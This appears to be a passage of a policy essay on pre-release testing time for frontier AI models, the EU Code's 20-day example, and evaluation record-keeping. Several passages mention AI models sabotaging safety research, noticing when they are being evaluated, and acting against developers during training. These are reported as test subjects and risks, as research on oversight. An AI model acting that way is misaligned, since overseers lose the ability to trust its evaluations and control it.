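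In August 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI released the model in September. A serious enough risk can evidently change a launch date, but it's less clear that testers could have got the same delay by saying they needed another week.

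When a checkpoint comes late, testing loses time because it is one of the last steps before release. If three earlier stages each take two days longer than planned and the launch date doesn't change, testers lose six days, even if they estimated their own work perfectly. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* includes a study in which such delays increased the pressure on a project. The reviewers concluded that time pressure seems most common in quality assurance, but they based this partly on the number of studies about it, which may only reflect researchers' interests.

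Faulty memory may still be a cause when a checkpoint arrives late, because the people training the model also have to estimate how long their work will take. If they remember their last training run as shorter than it was, they may promise the checkpoint sooner than they can deliver it. The testers would then lose time, and even a perfect log of past evaluations would not prevent it.

### Access that depends on the lab

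Companies give early access voluntarily, as Apollo Research (2026) also notes, so outside testers have little say over their schedules. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies largely decide what outsiders test, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. Companies may also demand results very quickly.

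Voluntary access explains why testers find it hard to insist on more time, but not why the time they get goes up as well as down. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew between February and August 2025, although its access was voluntary throughout. Something else must have changed, perhaps the launch schedule or how much OpenAI valued the evaluation.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, which could help to separate these causes. An evaluator who can already use each new checkpoint doesn't have to wait for an access window, so if evaluators inside the labs still run out of time, the launch date becomes a more likely explanation. However, they will still depend on the company for their position, and Kalkar and colleagues note existing questions about how much time they will have and what they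 may publish.

Even in a long testing window, a shared connection with a cap on requests can be the main limit, and larger tests also cost more to run. Other costs don't depend on time, so another month with the model would not help a tester who couldn't pay them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built around serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million.

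### When less time before release is enough

Labs can reasonably argue that fewer days of testing are sometimes enough. Automated tests are faster than they used to be, and Anthropic's automated red-teaming needed only a day or two to match or beat what people had found over weeks. Labs can also ask outsiders for narrower checks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes assessments in which outsiders review a lab's methods or repeat some of its tests to check its conclusions. This should usually take less time than designing a new evaluation. The Forum also says developers may involve outsiders at the times, and in the depth, most likely to produce useful results.

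Better access can save time too. OpenAI has given some testers early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, so they can study what a model can do without first spending days getting past its refusals. To establish that a particular short testing period was adequate, a lab would still have to show that its testers finished the work they thought necessary. Automation may not help much with the parts of that work that need expert judgement.

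A bigger objection is that the weeks just before release may be the wrong period to focus on. METR argued in 2025 that testing before release suits products such as cars, whose main danger is to the people who use them. An AI model can be dangerous while it is still inside the lab, because thieves could steal it, insiders could misuse it, or it could act against its developers' wishes during training. Releasing a model is also easier to undo than training one, since a company can withdraw a public service but the trained model can still be stolen.

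Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has argued more strongly that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during an evaluation, makes this easier to believe. Besides earlier tests, METR recommended stronger internal monitoring and better forecasts of what models will be able to do. It still considered testing before release necessary to prevent many kinds of misuse.

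If labs follow this advice, the published access windows could shrink while testing improves. For example, a lab might spend two days testing early checkpoints of one model and 18 days testing the final version. For the next model, it might spend 14 days on early checkpoints and six on the final version. The window for testing the final version would shrink by two thirds, but total testing time would still be 20 days. Whether testing improved would depend partly on how much the model changed after the early tests and which of those tests the lab repeated.

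### Three days against twenty

The size of a shortfall can also help test the memory explanation. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the 20 business days in the EU's guidance. Memory alone could explain that difference only if a planner remembered a 20-day evaluation as having lasted three days.

No error in the origami experiments is nearly that large. An error the size of the one in the worked schedule would give an estimate of about 15 days for work that took 20. Even the thesis students, who underestimated their finishing times by 39%, would have allowed about 12 days for it.

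Small errors could add up over several rounds, however. Suppose a lab always allows the time it remembers from the previous round, and always remembers that round as about a quarter shorter than it was. Testers cut their work to fit each time. Starting from 20 days, the successive windows would be:

20 → 14.8 → 11.0 → 8.1 → 6.0 → 4.5 → 3.3

Six such errors would reduce four weeks to just over three days, and a lab that releases a model every couple of months could make six within about a year. But this would produce a fairly steady decline, whereas METR's time with OpenAI's models grew for most of a year before it fell. UK AISI's time also seems to have halved in one step between Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, a fall about twice the size of the error in the origami experiment.

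The comparison with 20 days is imperfect because UK AISI may not have needed that long. It concentrated on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and it may have had suitable tests ready. If the work needed four days, a three-day window would be 75% of the right length, very close to what the origami error would produce. Errors in memory are therefore a poor explanation for the whole gap between three days and the guideline, but they could explain a gap of a day or two between the time UK AISI needed and the time it got. Settling that would require UK AISI's own estimate of how long the work would take.

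### Pressure on one release

The clearest sign of pressure inside a lab is still Anthropic's admission that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to help debug the model's own evaluations. Anthropic thought this had not created a significant risk because it considered models trained by its usual methods unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one.

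The second reason is a little circular, because some of that evidence may have come from software the model had helped to fix. UK AISI's separate tests found no cases of research sabotage, which makes the conclusion somewhat more reliable. Still, the use of the model shows how a shortage of time can affect an evaluation even when staff run every planned test, because they may check the results less carefully.

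Anthropic also called its safety evaluation of the model the most comprehensive it had attempted, which is compatible with the time pressure. For example, if a lab goes from 10 sets of tests in 20 days to 16 sets in 24 days, it spends more time on testing overall but has a day and a half for each set instead of two. Some of the growth in testing was hard to avoid, since the old tests of the model's safeguards were becoming too easy and Anthropic had written several harder ones. A planner who remembered the previous round perfectly could still have allowed too little time for this one.

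Anthropic's description is good evidence that the evaluation was rushed. It is weak evidence about the cause, because Anthropic does not link the pressure to a faulty memory or record, or explain who set the schedule.

Apollo's experience with the same model is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Apollo found no extreme misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

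Longer access might have given Apollo time to develop those experiments. But the immediate difficulty was the model's awareness of being tested, and Apollo and Anthropic don't blame the length of access in their joint summary. Even with an exact log of its previous evaluation, Apollo could not have known how much extra work this model would create.

UK AISI, by contrast, reported findings after only three working days. In its tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. The two organisations used different tests, and perhaps different checkpoints, so their results don't necessarily conflict. They suggest that the number of days is a poor measure of whether testers could reach a conclusion. UK AISI quickly answered part of a narrow question, while Apollo had up to twelve days before release and still needed new methods.

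### What short windows prevent

Charnock and colleagues give the fullest account of what testers lose when time is short. They argue that testers with one to three weeks can find obvious weaknesses using public benchmarks, basic prompts and familiar red-teaming methods, but usually can't build the special software that some models need to perform at their best. A model may therefore look safer than it is. More time can also keep testers from overestimating a model's danger, because they can repeat a test that gave an alarming result to see whether it holds up.

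The paper also discusses the drawbacks of longer testing windows. A lab needs staff to supervise outside testers, and it may have to delay the release. The model can also change a lot over 20 business days, so the testers' results may apply to a version the public never uses. A lab could reduce this last problem by giving testers an early checkpoint for building their methods and reserving several days for testing the final version.

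This account is based on published evaluations, earlier literature and discussions with experts. It does not include an experiment that gave similar teams different amounts of time with the same model and compared what they found. So "three weeks" is a rough description of current practice, and testers can sometimes work faster. METR, for example, gathered the main results for its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in about three days.

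An experiment on whether longer testing finds more problems would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could train a dangerous behaviour into a small model, then randomly assign teams three, ten or twenty days to look for it. If most teams found it within three days, extra time would matter little for that kind of problem. If the ten-day teams found it much more often than the three-day teams, labs would know how much they miss by stopping early. The researchers would need to use several behaviours, since an obvious one would make short tests look more effective than they are.

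### Records that could separate the causes

No lab appears to have published all the records needed to tell whether a low estimate shortened its testing. For the invented 27-day round, an investigator would want the estimate the testers made before they knew the launch date, a log of the earlier round, the original schedule with every later change, and a list of the tests planned and dropped.

Finding which record first shows too few days can help identify why testing was short. If the old log shows that the work took 27 days, but the early estimate was 20 and the lab scheduled exactly 20, the low estimate probably caused the shortage. If the testers asked for 27 days and the lab gave them 20, the launch date was more likely the cause. If the schedule allowed 27 days and the testers got 22, the investigator should check when the model arrived.

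The date testers receive a model needs its own reliable record, especially when a lab supplies several checkpoints. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that labs file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor before testing it. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies a model's exact weights. A dated hash would make it hard for a lab to confuse the day testers received an early version with the day they received the version it released.

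Changes to release dates could also help show whether a testing window was long enough. When OpenAI delayed Astra to improve security, its testers may have gained unplanned days. The original window was too short if they used those days for tests they had previously dropped, and probably long enough if they had already finished everything useful. OpenAI could check this by comparing the tests listed before the delay with those its staff completed.

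A lab could also test the memory explanation directly. Before each small evaluation, it could randomly decide whether planners see an accurate log of the previous one or rely on memory, then record how much time they request and how much they get. If planners with the log request and get more time than those without it, inaccurate memories had been shortening the tests. If they request more but don't get more, the lab has a scheduling problem that better records won't fix.

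## Minimum testing periods and record-keeping rules

If a rule guarantees testers 20 working days, it matters less whether a manager remembers the last round as taking 15 days or 20. A fixed minimum protects testing time from both low estimates and early launch dates, so a regulator doesn't have to work out which one shortened the schedule. It helps little when the work needs more than the minimum. In the invented example, the round needed 27 days and the manager remembered 20, so a 20-day rule would not have given testers any more time.

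Five figures have come up in recent rules and proposals, but only two of them are periods for testing.

| Period | Purpose | Force | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 business days, EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Designing, running and analysing tests | Example in a voluntary code | Expert judgement and negotiation |
| 20 business days, AEF-1 standard, 2025 | All stages of evaluating a very new system | Voluntary standard | Evaluators' judgement |
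| Up to 30 days, US executive order, June 2026 | Government access before release | Voluntary on paper | Unknown |
| 60 to 90 days, Dario Amodei, November 2026 | Wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Proposal for a law | Rough judgement |
| 14 days, Anthropic, November 2026 | Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Company experiment | Trial figure |

### Twenty business days

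The EU's AI Act obliges companies to evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote its chapter on safety and security. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must have time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. As an example, the appendix calls "at least 20 business days" a period that is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". (Systemic risks are large-scale ones, such as help with biological weapons.)

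Companies that sign the Code therefore commit to allowing enough time for the risk and the method, not to 20 days in every case. A company could reasonably defend ten days for an automated test it has run many times, while a new method might need more than 20. Charnock and colleagues call 20 days a "minimal requirement", which is stronger than the Code's wording supports.

The example covers a lab's own testers as well as outside ones. It applies to the full risk assessment before a model goes on the EU market, but not to the lighter checks that companies run during development. A company does not need outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

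It is less clear which days count. The Code counts test design toward the 20 days, and testers can do much of it before they receive the model. In the invented cyberattack evaluation, 22 business days passed between the start of preparation and the end of access. Leaving out the three days the team spent waiting for a checkpoint gives 19, and counting only the access window gives 12. Only the first total reaches 20, so the evaluation could pass or fail depending on how a regulator reads the Code.

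The example also doesn't specify which checkpoint starts the testing period. If the period starts with the first one, a lab could supply an early version for 18 days and the release candidate for two. If it restarts with every new checkpoint, a small bug fix could delay a release by four weeks, and labs might avoid making useful fixes. A sensible compromise might be 20 days in total, with at least five on the release candidate.

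Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Code states, however, that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, the people who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations.

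AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers. As quoted by miclchen, it describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for all the stages of evaluating "substantially novel systems". This is narrower than the EU example, which concerns most risks and methods. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the forum designed the standard for outside evaluations of developers' systems, so it doesn't cover a lab's internal testing. AEF-1 has no legal force of its own, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office, which oversees the Code, endorsed its key provisions.

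A rule that counts only days also leaves out how much access testers have. Charnock and colleagues point out that deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. For example, if testers can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, they need fewer runs to get a precise result. A lab could satisfy a 20-day rule with shallow access and learn less than it would from ten days of deeper access.

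### Government access and waits between models

The American figure is a maximum rather than a minimum. The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, so two days would also fit the wording. A full 30 days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, about the same as the EU example, but officials could have access to a model for that long and test it for only three days.

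The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A lab that saw this may not feel free to refuse access.

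In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that the law should make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Both waits are meant to slow development. Anthropic's staff can run safety tests during the 14 days, but the wait ends on schedule even if nobody has tested anything. A lab could also observe a 90-day wait and still give outside testers only three days before a public release.

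### Where the figures come from

None of the five figures appears to come from recorded durations of past evaluations.

Samwald and colleagues do not explain how they chose 20 business days. Independent experts led the drafting and companies commented on the drafts, so the figure probably reflects expert judgement and negotiation. The Code uses the same figure in a second example, for how long a company might keep a public call for evaluators open. Finding a tester and testing a model have little in common, which suggests that the drafters chose four working weeks as a convenient round number.

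The figure can't be an average of the time outside testers had been given. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no company appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days, and most of the published periods are much shorter. The drafters may have asked evaluators how long they needed, which would be a better basis than past practice, but evaluators who kept no logs would have had to answer from memory.

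AEF-1 gives the same number, but this is weak confirmation. Kalkar and colleagues cite a version updated in December 2025, five months after the Code came out, so the figure may come from the Code. AEF-1 also shares an author, Aidan Homewood of GovAI, with the paper by Charnock and colleagues. But Elizabeth Barnes of METR and other people who run evaluations for a living co-wrote AEF-1, and their judgement of how long the work takes is worth more than a guess.

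Charnock and colleagues don't seem entirely sure how much testers can do in 20 days. They propose three levels of access and allow at least 20 business days even at the lowest. Yet they say testers at that level have too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, which the Code's 20 days are supposed to allow.

Amodei's range is wide and tentative, and Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, so neither seems to be based on measurement. The basis for the American figure may be hard to find out. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

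A regulator with good records could set a better minimum testing period. Suppose it had logs from 50 evaluations of new models, and testers had finished their planned work within 20 business days in 30 of them and within 26 in 40. A 20-day minimum would then be long enough for 60% of evaluations, and a 26-day minimum for 80%. The regulator could set separate minimums for routine automated tests and for red-teaming with new methods. The logs would need to show how long the full planned work took, because a minimum based on shortened rounds would be too short.

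### What labs must write down

The EU Code requires a company to give the AI Office a Model Report before or at a model's release. The report describes how the company ran and scored its evaluations, and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. It must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

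The documentation measures don't explicitly require anyone to record how long a test took. The closest requirement is to describe "the access and other resources" that internal and external evaluators received. Time is one of the resources that Appendix 3.4 guarantees, so the AI Office could argue that the description should include it. Even then, a company could report that testers had 20 days without recording how many they used.

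The Code is stricter about incidents. Companies must report the start and end dates of a serious incident, or their best approximations, and keep the documentation for at least five years. Its introduction explains that they can't leave this until afterwards because the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten. Information about failed test runs is often scattered too, and may be lost in the same way. But companies don't have to keep records of their processes and key decisions in one place, and may compile them when the AI Office asks, so a lab could end up reconstructing an evaluation from old messages and people's memories two years later.

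California's SB 53 requires companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If a company redacts one of these documents, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. Reports of critical safety incidents must include a date, but the law's list of what to publish about assessments doesn't include how long they took.

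SB 53 could still make a lab keep such records if the lab promised to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, such as 20 business days for testers, and to promise "appropriate" time instead, which carries very little risk of a fine. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and vague commitments often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

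New York's legislature came closest to requiring a full test record. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so companies' final duties may differ from the June wording. Even that stronger wording did not clearly require developers to record how long tests took, because a third party can replicate a test without knowing how many people worked on it or for how long.

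Some outside testers already go further than these laws. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, promises to disclose its access window in its reports. If its access or other resources were insufficient, it also promises to explain the likely effect on its conclusions. These disclosures would help outsiders compare access from one model to the next, but SecureBio doesn't promise to disclose active testing time or staff hours.

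### Anthropic's central records

Anthropic plans to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It wants AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.

Anthropic is building these records for security and oversight. The goal doesn't mention scheduling, but the records could still help with it. If safety evaluations count as critical development, the records might show when each checkpoint became available and when each test run started, failed or finished. Anthropic could then work out how long testers had access to each checkpoint without relying on memory. The records would be less useful for measuring effort, and they might not show why a team dropped a test.

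Combining the two purposes may make testers less willing to write "I set this up wrong and lost two days", because they would be writing it in a system also used to look for suspicious insiders. People report more mistakes when they don't expect punishment, so Anthropic might get more honest notes if it kept them in a separate log and used the central records only to check the dates.

### A record for one evaluation

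A useful record can fit on a page. The invented example below covers a test of whether a model can sabotage a company's code without a reviewer noticing. All dates are in 2027, 18 January is a Monday, and the example assumes no public holidays.

| Item | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 18–29 January | 18 January–2 February |
| Access window | 1–26 February | 3–26 February |
| First checkpoint received | 1 February | 3 February |
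| Release candidate received | 10 February | 15 February |
| Waiting for a checkpoint | None | 11–12 February |
| Active testing time | 18 working days | 16 working days |
| Writing the report | 1–3 March | 1–4 March |
| Testers' hours, preparation | 160 | 192 |
| Testers' hours, testing | 432 | 384 |
| Testers' hours, report | 48 | 64 |
| Lab engineers' hours | 20 | 45 |
| Computing, in chip-hours | 2,000 | 2,600 |
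| Failed runs | None | 4–5 February, wrong settings (48 testers' hours, 700 chip-hours) |
| Sets of tests | 5 | 4 |
| Tests dropped | None | Long tasks, on 22 February; testers estimated 4 more working days |
| Reason for stopping | All tests finished | Access ended, and the lab refused an extension |
| Model released | 5 March | 5 March |

The testers wrote the 18-day estimate on 11 January, before they knew the launch date. The record should keep the original estimate and its date, even if someone later revises the plan.

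The testers worked exactly the 640 hours they had planned but completed only four of the five sets, so a one-line summary of the hours would wrongly suggest a perfect estimate. With the four extra days, active testing would have taken 20 working days, 11% more than the estimate. The next planner should start from 20 days, which includes the two lost to the failed run.

The record also helps to explain the four missing days. The late first checkpoint used up the plan's two spare days. The wait for the release candidate then took two days out of the schedule, and the estimate was two days too low. Someone who had only the dates of the access window could easily have blamed the whole shortage on the late checkpoints.

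The four-day entry for the dropped tests is the least certain, because nobody ran them and the figure is a guess. If the team runs them on the next model, it can compare the guess with the actual time.

### The costs of keeping it

A daily log takes little staff time. If three testers spend five minutes a day on it for 16 days, and someone spends two hours checking it, the total is six hours, or about 1% of the testers' 640 hours of work. Preparing an evidence-based timeline afterwards takes about as long, but a daily log also records effort. A log with too many fields takes more time, and testers will probably fill in a 60-field form carelessly, particularly in the last days before a release.

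The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. A list of checkpoint dates could reveal a lab's release plans to competitors, and a detailed account of a failed run might describe a weakness that someone could exploit. The lab can avoid most of this risk by publishing the dates after release and keeping the technical details private. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a precedent for this.

A record of duration also doesn't need to contain the tests themselves, which evaluators sometimes hide even from the lab. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. A record of that pilot could list "set 3, 400 questions" without revealing any of them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends being as transparent as possible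 by default. For exceptions, evaluators could reasonably follow SecureBio, which marks each redaction and indicates whether it materially affects the conclusions.

The hardest problem is that people may record flattering numbers. If a regulator checks that testers had 20 business days, a lab has a reason to open their accounts before the model works properly and count from that date. Testers who want another contract may leave out a failed run that was their own fault, or describe a dropped test as unnecessary. A lab could also pad its time estimates so that it always seems to finish early. Required records could therefore be less accurate than the private notes people keep now.

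Labs can reduce the problem by having software record as many entries as possible. An access log shows when the model first answered a request, and computing records show runs that nobody mentioned. An auditor could compare a few records with these logs each year, but would need access to information that labs normally keep private. MINT Research describes such access as becoming a legal obligation and mentions an Illinois law, SB 315, signed in 2026. Records of staff hours and reasons for dropping tests would still depend on people's honesty, so a lab should avoid using them to judge individual testers.
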